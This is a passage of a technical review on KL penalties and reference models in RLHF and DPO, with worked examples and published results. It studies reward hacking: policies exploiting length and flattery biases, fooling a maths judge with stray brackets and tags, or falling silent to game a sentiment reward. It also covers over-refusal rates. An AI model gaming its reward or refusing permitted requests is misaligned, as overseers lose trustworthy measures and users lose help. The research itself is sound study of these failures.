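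When the reference model is already safe, staying close to it can preserve that safety, just as staying close to a harmful model preserves harm. In one experiment, fine-tuning a chat model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23%, though nothing in the task was harmful. When a constraint kept the model close to the reference, more strongly on the first five tokens than on the rest, the rate was only 3% and the summaries were nearly as good. On school mathematics, however, the constraint reduced accuracy from 42% to 37%.

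Newer training can change a model's predictions in other places. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studied a model that assesses a request before deciding how to respond. Safety training changed its predictions throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision, and very little after that. Spreading the change evenly across positions isn't an improvement in itself. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) presents an even spread as a sign of deep safety, with a divergence of about 5 at most positions and nearly 8 at some later ones. But the garbled summaries of 2020 were also a little over 5 nats per token from their reference, although the two were measured differently.

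### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Some researchers think that making a model more harmless unavoidably makes it less able or less helpful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as general performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice". Huang and colleagues more cautiously describe a trade-off that seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Park argues that if a vendor limits how far a model's advice can diverge from its default, that one limit has to cover both preventing harmful advice and allowing legitimate changes of advice.

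For skills such as mathematics, the evidence better supports the opposing view that the losses come from poor rewards and data. The safe policy leaves responses that use these skills almost unchanged, and Xie and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by changing only the wording of the data. Park's budget can also differ between contexts, so a tight limit on questions about weapons needn't restrict advice about hiring.

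Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict when the help a user wants is itself harmful. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. By their definition, a fuller answer is more helpful, and no reward model could make it harmless. Requests with both innocent and dangerous uses are harder still, because whether an answer is harmful depends on who receives it. Even with a perfectly accurate judge, someone would still have to decide how many innocent users to refuse in order to stop each dangerous one.

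Better data can make that trade-off much more favourable. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones to the training data, their model's refusals of such prompts fell from 48% to 22%, while its average score on two safety tests fell from 99 to 96. Kim and Lee found a similar trade-off when toxicity was already low. Their variant of DPO gave fewer evasive replies than ordinary DPO, but it left 1.2% of replies toxic instead of 0.2%. The conflict remains in both studies. Even with the added prompts, Sun and colleagues' model refused more of the harmless requests than it had before any safety training, when it refused fewer than 5%.

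## Exploiting the reward in fluent text

The reference model already writes fluent needless refusals and harmful advice some of the time. It also writes many other fluent responses that score well without being good. Flattery, padding and confident falsehoods, for example, are common in human writing, so they are seldom improbable under the reference model. A policy can therefore exploit errors in its reward, which researchers call reward hacking, without moving far from the reference model.

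### Padding, flattery and false answers

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem, and the reference model praises it half the time. A policy that always praises it is 0.7 nats from the reference model. If the reference model gives a particular wrong date for a battle one time in twenty, a policy that always gives that date is 3 nats away. The gibberish in the paracetamol example was 60 nats away.

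A bias towards length increases the reward gradually as an answer gets longer. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. The reward model adds 0.01 points for each extra word, useful or not. At a beta of 0.25, the penalised optimum has an average length of 300 words. Its divergence from the reference model is only 2 nats, or about 0.005 nats a token, and every sentence in the longer answers can read normally.

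Real reward models have biases like these. The reward models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* favoured longer summaries, and the policies in *Constitutional AI* learned to reassure hostile users that they were valued. Premise 2 says that the reward is reliable only on familiar responses, but it can still be wrong about some of those. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model's preferences with those of a stronger "gold" model. The two agreed on 76% of pairs when the responses used only tokens that were plausible given the reward model's training data, and on 58% otherwise. Even on familiar text, then, the reward model disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of pairs.

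### When rare errors are very large

A reward can also fail by scoring a few responses far too high. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty may fail to protect against such errors at all, however large beta is. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

We can treat each response's reward as its usefulness plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. For example, if errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1, errors above 100 occur on average once in a million responses.

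We can build a policy from the reference model by raising the total probability of all responses with errors above t to 1/√t, while keeping the relative odds within that group and within the rest unchanged. The average error above t is 1.5 × t, so the average reward rises by about 1.5 × √t. The earlier formula for changing the share of one kind of response gives the divergence.

| Errors above | New share of responses | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
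|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

Further down the table, the reward rises without limit and the divergence approaches zero, but usefulness hardly changes. If usefulness follows a bell curve, a policy at a given divergence can raise its average by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation in the last row. At a beta of 1, the policy in that row gains 15,000 points of reward and incurs a penalty of 0.0045. No policy is optimal, because a more extreme one always scores higher after the penalty.

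This happens because moving a small probability p to responses that originally had probability q adds about p × log(p/q) to the KL divergence. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows much more slowly than the errors. If errors exceeded t with probability e^−t, the logarithm would grow as fast as t. Moving a probability of 10/t to responses with errors above t would then add about 10 nats, however large t was.

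When usefulness and error have light tails, loosening the penalty can raise usefulness even if most of the reward is error. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for usefulness and 2 for error. The model that maximises the penalised reward then raises average usefulness by 1/beta and average error by 4/beta. At a beta of 1, usefulness rises by 1 point and error by 4, at a divergence of 2.5 nats. At a beta of 0.25, usefulness rises by 4 points and error by 16, at a divergence of 40 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that usefulness grows without limit as beta approaches zero, provided that usefulness and error are independent and light-tailed and that usefulness has no upper bound.

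Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice: one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, and Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. On 30,000 random token sequences, the Pythia model's rewards looked light-tailed, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were close to a bell curve. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.2, compared with 0.3 for the chat model's ordinary text. Its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

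This is reassuring about heavy tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with high penalised rewards exist, not that training would find them. A developer can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap is a drawback where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading system with a capped reward receives the same reward for an enormous gain as for one that just reaches the cap.

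If the errors have light tails, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of usefulness, and they show that even a slight dependence can be enough. Suppose usefulness has a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its scores for middling ones, those within 1 of the average, have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of usefulness. Even so, among responses that score above 6, middling ones outnumber excellent ones by about a million to one.

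### A reference model that is only guessing

Even a perfect measure of distance from the reference model would be of limited use if that model sometimes behaved badly. Language models imitate people imperfectly, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an optimiser can exploit the differences between a model and the people it imitates. Suppose careful people never give a certain dangerous answer, but a model trained to imitate them gives it 1% of the time because its training data contains too few similar cases to rule it out. A policy that also gives the answer 1% of the time can have zero divergence from the model. The people's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats, but the policy's divergence from the people is infinite.

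Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave. Each hypothesis is a program, and each additional bit of length halves its initial weight. For any program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then starts pursuing the reward. Both programs fit the data equally well because the event hasn't happened yet. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the longer program has about a billionth of the shorter one's weight. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most 30 × log 2, or about 21 nats.

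That KL divergence covers everything the policy does afterwards, so over 1,000 later responses it averages 0.02 nats each. More data on human behaviour leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but this hardly helps because the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extraordinarily slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

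Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model without instruction tuning. The policy played a teacher, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The reward was how positive each reply sounded to a sentiment classifier. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. With an ordinary fixed penalty, the policy either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

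The policy learned to say nothing. At 20 nats, most of its divergence from the original model came in its first few turns. After that, both sides stayed silent, which added almost no further divergence. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns and more rewards. At 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the original model the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policies and 89% with the 20-nat ones.

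In longer conversations, the same total budget produced silence at least as often. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the divergence per token is small, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total. They also doubt that a teacher would keep ignoring a student in even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral was trained on. Making an event with that probability certain takes a divergence of ten nats, so Mixtral probably treated persistent silence as more likely than it is among real teachers.

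The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can behave in a simple, unhelpful way without moving far from the reference model, but not that the policies with the highest rewards are generally simple. There were only seven runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one in which the policy had learned too little. Silence might also be a much larger departure from an instruction-tuned reference model, because such a model is trained on complete answers.

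One proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis about how people behave. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 5%, 3% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the imitator's hypotheses include the correct one, a policy close to the imitator is at least as close to the people. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator for language.

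### Chi-squared penalties

Another approach is to keep the usual reference model but measure distance from it with the chi-squared divergence. This is based on the average of the ratio policy(y)/reference(y) over the policy's responses, while KL divergence uses the average of the ratio's logarithm. The chi-squared divergence therefore grows much faster when the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

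| How often the reference gives the policy's only response | KL divergence (nats) | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One time in 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| One time in 10 | 2.3 | 10 |
| One time in a million | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |
| The gibberish string | 60 | about 10^26 |

The average ratio limits how much reward errors can grow as the policy moves. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of e on the reference model's responses, a standard inequality gives

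average error on the policy's responses ≤ e × √( average ratio ).

For example, if e is 0.5 and the average ratio is 4, the average error is at most 1 point. KL divergence gives no such guarantee. The last policy in the table for the heavy-tailed example had a KL divergence of only 0.0045 but an average ratio of about 10^16.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, illustrate the difference with four responses. In one version of their example, the reference model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time and a worthless answer almost all the rest of the time. One time in 2,000 it gives an excellent answer, worth 1, and one time in 2,000 it gives a different worthless answer. The training data contain neither rare answer, and the reward model happens to score them the wrong way round. At a beta of 0.05, the optimal policy under a KL penalty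 gives the rare worthless answer 96% of the time. Under a chi-squared penalty with the same beta, it gives the decent answer more than 99% of the time.

Doubling beta would reduce the KL policy's mistake to 13%, but Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate example no beta gives DPO a good result. Adding a supervised term to DPO, as Liu and colleagues suggested, also fails in that example. Huang and colleagues' method replaces the log ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. They used it to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o to compare the model's summaries with baseline summaries.

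| Beta | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared method | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings, the methods performed about equally, so the new loss mainly helped when beta was small or training was long. It also kept the policy much closer to the reference model at the same beta. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a stronger constraint, which a larger beta would also provide.

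Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same penalty from a different starting point. They assume only that the reward and true quality have a correlation of c on the reference model's responses. Measuring both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true quality ≥ ( gain in reward − √( (1 − c²) × (average ratio − 1) ) ) / c.

If the correlation c is 0.8, the average ratio is 5, and the reward has risen by 2 standard deviations, then true quality has risen by at least 1 standard deviation. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this result.

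In their language model experiment, a large reward model stood in for true quality and a smaller one provided the training reward. The starting model scored 16.37. Training lowered this to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty and to 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The two penalised results differ by less than the variation between random seeds under the KL penalty.

The differences were larger in tasks where actions have lasting consequences. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that chose doses close to the reference policy's could still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range, because small differences in dose added up. Penalising unusual glucose levels worked much better than penalising unusual doses. For a single chatbot response the two approaches are the same, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that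 use tools or hold long conversations.

Chi-squared penalties do little to reduce flattery or needless refusals, because the reference model already produces both. In the paracetamol example, a chi-squared penalty with a beta of 0.1 removes almost all the gibberish, which a KL penalty with the same beta does not, but the optimal model under the chi-squared penalty still refuses every time.

### Support-based penalties, cautious rewards and gradient regularisation

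Dai and colleagues train the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data as well as to score responses, so that it can be used to identify unfamiliar responses. If the policy chooses a token that this prediction rules out, their method assigns that choice the lowest possible value and leaves the values of all other choices unchanged. The policy can therefore move freely among responses the reward model should be able to score reliably, whereas a KL penalty restricts movement everywhere. In their experiments, the method prevented over-optimisation better than the alternatives they tried. But it does not penalise padding, flattery or most false statements, because these consist entirely of familiar tokens.

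A different approach is to make the reward model more cautious and drop the penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to choose the best of several responses. They then train the model to score those chosen responses lower relative to ordinary ones while still predicting the human comparisons, so a response keeps its high score only if the comparisons support it.

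Choosing summaries with the adjusted model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also used it to train a policy without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference but performed about as well as, or better than, policies trained with DPO and with Huang and colleagues' method. This is good evidence that distance from the reference isn't harmful in itself. However, the adjusted model is fitted to human comparisons, so it will reward length or flattery if the labellers do.

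A method from 2026 changes the optimiser. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a wrong answer might score highly only with one peculiar arrangement of brackets. Near such a peak, small changes to the policy change the reward sharply. Their method therefore maximises

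average reward − gamma × ( length of the reward's gradient )²,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the policy's parameters and gamma sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the second term, they compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it and compute it again. In one of their experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

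The clearest test used school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge. The judge had the correct answers, but policies learned to fool it with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows accuracy on these problems and win rates from a separate instruction-following experiment. All the policies are versions of Qwen 2.5.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Instruction win rate, 3 billion parameters |
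|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 1.9% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty in the instruction experiment, which makes that comparison fairer. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas tokens are discrete, and they warn that the method could favour broad, flat errors. A length bonus may be one, because the score rises steadily over a wide range of answers instead of peaking at one answer.

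### What the KL penalty still does well

The same experiments also offer support for the KL penalty. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language model test, it achieved 98% of the improvement that a chi-squared penalty gave over no penalty. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics test, the model's score collapsed to 1.9% without the KL penalty but clearly improved on the starting model's with it. The penalty needs only the reference model's probabilities for text the policy has already written, so there is no additional network to train. Most of the evidence for the replacements comes from models with a few billion parameters or fewer, so their advantages may not carry over to the largest models.

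KL divergence is also a better choice than some obvious alternatives. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved regardless of where it went. Under that limit, the best policy increases the probability only of the actions with the highest reward, even if the reference model almost never takes them. KL divergence penalizes such moves heavily. Huang and colleagues also keep a KL term in their method, because without it they could not turn the chi-squared penalty into a loss on pairs.

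The penalty's designers wanted to stop policies from drifting into text that no longer resembled language, and it does that easily. Preventing padding or flattery, however, requires a reward that detects them. Developers can correct the score for length if they know that the reward model favours long answers, but the divergence from the starting model gives little indication of that bias.

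## Which model to stay close to, and by what means

A KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, good or bad. Whether premise 1 holds, that the reference model's responses are mostly coherent and useful, therefore depends on which model the developers freeze. They also choose how to keep the policy near that model, and a penalty in the reward is one of several ways.

### Pretrained and instruction-tuned references

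Pretrained and instruction-tuned models both write fluent text, so staying close to either one discourages gibberish. But they respond differently to requests. A pretrained model may follow a question about paracetamol with more questions, as on a forum page. The table gives invented probabilities for that prompt and the divergence of a policy that always behaves as described.

| Behaviour | Pretrained model | Divergence (nats) | Instruction-tuned model | Divergence (nats) |
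|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and stops | 2% | 3.9 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Refuses | 0.1% | 6.9 | 10% | 2.3 |
| Continues like a forum page | 97.9% | 0.02 | 0.01% | 9.2 |

A policy has to move 3.9 nats from the pretrained reference just to behave like an assistant, and a large beta pulls it back towards the forum page. It barely has to move from the instruction-tuned reference to answer, but the same is true of habits that came with the instruction data, such as refusal. The odds of an answer against a refusal are 20 to 1 under the pretrained model and 9 to 1 under the instruction-tuned one. A two-point reward error in favour of refusal therefore makes refusal the likelier response at any beta below 0.67 with the pretrained reference, and at any beta below 0.91 with the instruction-tuned one.

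The instruction-tuned model is more clearly the better reference for harmful requests. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the pretrained Llama-2-7B responded harmfully to 69% of harmful instructions, so a policy that never responds harmfully is at least 1.2 nats away from it. The chat version responded harmfully to only 1.5%, so such a policy could be as little as 0.02 nats away from that model.

Developers can also prepare a reference model for the task. Ziegler and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to continue stories, so they first trained it on books. They then divided its logits by 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. For example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 69%, 26% and 5%. The penalty then kept the policy close to this adjusted model rather than the original GPT-2.

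A weak or outdated reference causes a different problem, because the penalty also applies to correcting its mistakes. Suppose its training data ended before an election, and it names the previous president 99 times in 100 and the new one once. Always naming the new one gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, so at a beta of 0.1 the correction has to raise the reward by about half a point. That is a modest requirement if the reward model scores the new name higher, but developers often build the reward model from the same instruction-tuned model, which has the same outdated information. If the reference gives the right answer only once in a million attempts, the policy will hardly ever produce it during training, so there will be almost no correct answers to reinforce. Training on more example answers would help with this problem, unlike lowering beta.

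### The skills InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues ran the main historical test of what a reference model protects by measuring InstructGPT's performance on public benchmarks that had little to do with the preference training. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD v2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with KL penalty | The same, with pretraining text |
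|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, examples in the prompt | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, examples in the prompt | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the model's SQuAD v2 score by about a quarter, despite the penalty. On DROP with no examples in the prompt, most of the loss was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is inexact because reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, trained for two passes through the example answers instead of sixteen, with some pretraining text mixed in. Even so, a penalty that keeps the policy near a supervised model cannot restore a skill that model has lost.

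Ouyang and colleagues then strengthened the penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising beta as high as 2.0, a hundred times the default, and measuring divergence from pretrained GPT-3. Scores on SQuAD v2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The results were similar when they measured divergence from the supervised model instead.

Mixing in pretraining text worked better. The full objective became

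average penalised reward + gamma × average log policy( pretraining text ),

with gamma set to 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every response the policy wrote, or about two million in all. On the small model, any gamma of at least 20 reversed the losses on both reading tests. The reward fell somewhat, but labellers' preferences barely changed. On the large model, the added text restored SQuAD v2 completely and the other tests in part.

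Adding pretraining text also brought back some of the faults of pretraining. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the small GPT-3 gave true answers 31% of the time. Reinforcement learning with only the KL penalty raised this to 55%, and adding the text lowered it to 30%. The large model lost much less, scoring 71% with the text and 76% without it, against 28% for the original GPT-3.

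### Why closeness on the training prompts is not enough

The penalty averages over the policy's responses to the training prompts, but the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. A change that improves answers to customers' requests can therefore also change how the model translates French. InstructGPT's fine-tuning prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96% of the data was English. If one prompt in a thousand asks for a translation, and the policy diverges by 5 nats on those prompts, the average divergence rises by 0.005 nats. This lowers the average reward by only 0.0001 at a beta of 0.02, and by only 0.01 at a beta of 2. If no prompt asks for a translation, the penalty has no direct effect on translation at any beta.

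The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. It also measures divergence in the opposite direction, because

−average log policy( text ) = KL( pretraining text ‖ policy ) + a constant.

This divergence averages over existing text, so it grows when the policy becomes worse at predicting ordinary writing, a change that hardly affects the usual penalty. But the pretraining term would do little to stop a policy from answering customers with high-scoring nonsense if it still predicted web pages well. The term therefore complements the penalty. The supervised terms that some developers add to DPO work similarly on a much narrower set of texts.

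Changes that spread beyond the training prompts can also be useful. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French and to answer questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Developers can't tell from the divergence on the training prompts whether such a change is good or bad, so they have to test the skills they want to keep.

### A fixed beta or a fixed target

The simplest method is to choose beta before training and keep it fixed. Ouyang and colleagues compared several values in runs that also trained on pretraining text, and asked people to rate the results. Values of 0 and 2 both did poorly, and the best were around 0.01 and 0.02. This is some of the better evidence for an explicit penalty, because people judged the results. It does not show that the penalty beats early stopping, since an earlier checkpoint of the run with no penalty might have been rated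 higher than the final one.

A fixed beta leaves the final distance uncertain. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used fixes the distance and lets beta vary:

error = ( measured KL − target ) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new beta = beta × ( 1 + 0.1 × error ).

Suppose the target is 6 nats, beta is 0.1 and the measured divergence is 9 nats. The divergence is 50% above the target, so the error reaches its limit of 0.2 and beta rises by 2% to 0.102. If the next batch measures 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and beta rises by 1% to 0.103. The limit stops one noisy measurement from changing beta much, but it also makes doubling beta take at least 35 steps.

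The controller made experiments easier to compare. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues held small policies to a target of 8 nats and trained them either on a sentiment classifier's scores or on a reward model that had learned from judgements simulated with that classifier. With 20,000 to 60,000 judgements, the learned reward did nearly as well as the classifier. All the policies had the same target, so a difference in distance could not explain that result.

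A fixed KL target is risky for a product. The controller lowers beta whenever the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is below the target, even if the policy can raise the reward further only by exploiting the reward's mistakes. With the faulty reward in the paracetamol example, a target of 2 nats produces a policy that refuses about 95% of the time.

### Moving the reference during training

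Some developers update the reference model during training to avoid what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the "stale reference model problem". As the policy improves, its distance from a fixed reference grows until the constraint prevents further progress. In DPO, this happens because the gradient from each pair shrinks as the pair's margin grows. At a beta of 0.1, a pair with a margin of 20 has a weight of 0.12. Copying the policy into the reference resets the margin to zero and the weight to 0.5, its value at the start of training.

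Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two versions of this. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every so many steps. A soft update moves the reference part of the way at every step:

reference ← alpha × policy + (1 − alpha) × reference,

where the formula applies to the models' parameters. With alpha at 0.6, one of their main settings, each update closes 60% of the gap, so the reference is never far behind. Such a reference limits how quickly the policy changes and puts almost no limit on how far it eventually goes.

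On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, a Llama-3-8B model with basic instruction tuning scored 8.5%. Ordinary DPO raised this to 18.2%, soft updates to the reference model to 27.3%, and hard updates to 27.7%. Updating helped much less when training started from the official instruction-tuned Llama, raising the score from 40.3% to about 43%. This is consistent with a moving reference helping most when the original is weak. However, the scores for ordinary DPO came from another team's runs of the same set-up. Soft updates also did worse than ordinary DPO in a dialogue test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, winning 35% of comparisons and losing 41%.

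Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared models at equal divergence from the original supervised model. GPT-4 rated their responses to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At small divergences the methods scored about the same. At larger ones, models whose reference model was updated during training scored higher, and ordinary DPO began to deteriorate sooner. Two models equally far from the original can therefore differ in quality, depending on how they were trained.

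In theory, moving the reference has the same effect as lowering beta. If a policy reaches its penalised optimum and then becomes the new reference, a second round with the same reward gives

reference × exp( r / beta ) × exp( r / beta ) = reference × exp( 2r / beta ),

before rescaling, which is the optimum for half the original beta. In the paracetamol example, one round at a beta of 1 produces refusals 45% of the time, two rounds produce them 86% of the time and five rounds 99.96%. Repeated updates therefore compound any error in the reward. Since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that simply lowering beta did not match their results, the benefit they measured must come from the course of training and not from a better target. Wolf and colleagues' experiments are a further reason for caution, because their policies did best when each round started again from the supervised model.

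A different kind of reset pulls the policy back toward the starting model. The developer keeps a running average of the policy's parameters, periodically resets the policy to that average, and then resets the average to the starting model. Each reset undoes some of the policy's recent changes, but the policy recovers quickly because the average keeps part of what it learned. In tests that included a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B, this method produced higher rewards with less drift in the same number of steps.

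### Averaging the starting and trained models

A developer can also train first and move back towards the start afterwards. Weight averaging takes each parameter of the starting model and the matching parameter of the trained one, and computes

new parameter = (1 − alpha) × starting value + alpha × trained value.

The averaged model is the starting model when alpha is 0 and the trained model when alpha is 1. Trying another value takes no further training. Unlike a KL penalty, averaging affects the model on every prompt, including those unlike anything in the preference data.

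Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured how much ability a three-billion-parameter model lost as its reward rose. They trained it by repeatedly sampling several responses, keeping the one with the highest score and fine-tuning on it. Translation and reading comprehension declined throughout, while common-sense reasoning improved at first, then declined. They compared averaging the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models with early stopping, penalties on changes to the parameters, training only a small set of added parameters, and distillation, which penalises differences between the two models' outputs. All of these methods preserved some ability but lowered the reward. Averaging gave the best combinations of ability and reward almost everywhere, and a comparison with the KL penalty in PPO led to a similar conclusion.

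Lin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and an averaged model can use both. They expected this to help most in the lowest layers, where the features are basic enough to serve every task. When they averaged only the lowest eight of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores rose.

Giving each third of the network its own alpha improved all three scores of Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, but a trade-off would have lowered at least one of the scores.

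Lin and colleagues also tried mixing in pretraining text, as OpenAI had done. They used four times as much of it as preference data, but this still did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, perhaps because the sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. InstructGPT used twice as much pretraining text relative to its other training data, and a different training algorithm, so the result doesn't show that averaging would have worked better for OpenAI. Averaging restores the starting model's faults along with its skills. If the starting model complied with dangerous requests, averaging can make the trained model comply more often.

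### Blending the models as they write

Finding a good beta normally means training a model for each candidate value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to estimate the results from a single trained model. The optimal policy for a given beta is the reference multiplied by exp( r / beta ) and rescaled. Dividing beta by a number λ raises the exponential to the power λ, so

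new policy ∝ reference × ( trained / reference )^λ.

Taking logs turns this into a weighted sum of the two models' logits:

new logits = λ × trained logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits.

When λ is 0, the output comes from the reference, and when λ is 1, it comes from the trained model. Above 1, the output moves further from the reference than the trained model's does, as though beta had been smaller. In the paracetamol example, the log odds of refusal are −2.2 under the reference and −0.2 under the model trained at a beta of 1. With λ at 2, the blend's log odds are 1.8, so it refuses 86% of the time, which is exactly the optimum for a beta of 0.5.

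The formula is exact for whole responses, but language models generate one token at a time, and blending at each token is only an approximation. The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum. Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on summaries of Reddit posts by training a model at a beta of 0.1, blending it with the reference at six strengths, and retraining models at the corresponding betas. The blended and retrained models performed similarly in a judge model's comparisons, even with λ well above 1. In both sets of results, smaller betas won more comparisons, which showed that the default of 0.1 had been too strong.

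Liu and colleagues used the method to vary λ in Zephyr-7B and asked each version how to make a fake credit card. With λ at 0, the model gave instructions. At one sixth, it said that it did not condone crime and then offered a general overview. At 1, it advised against the idea. At 10, it still objected, but words ran together and the text began to lose coherence. This is one prompt and one model, but the order of the changes matches the calculations in nats, in which a policy can become harmless well before its text breaks down.

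Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues suggest using the blend to find promising betas and then retraining only at those values. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoid this overhead by training a single new model using blended logits from a reference model and an already trained one. Their version of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model used 55% fewer tokens with no loss of performance, compared with a 34% reduction for DeepScaleR-1.5B.

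### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on preference training mostly keeps a reference model. Lambert notes that a KL penalty is still standard in RLHF. For DPO, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a fixed reference as the normal case and a gradually updated one as a variant. Developers can already use this variant in TRL, an open-source training library.

Researchers disagree on whether the reference model is worth the extra memory and computation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that it doubles the amount needed of both, and describes one line of work that removes it and another that keeps it for stability and updates it during training. The survey also cites a finding that policies degenerate badly without the constraint. SimPO's results show that this does not always happen, at least in short runs with low learning rates.

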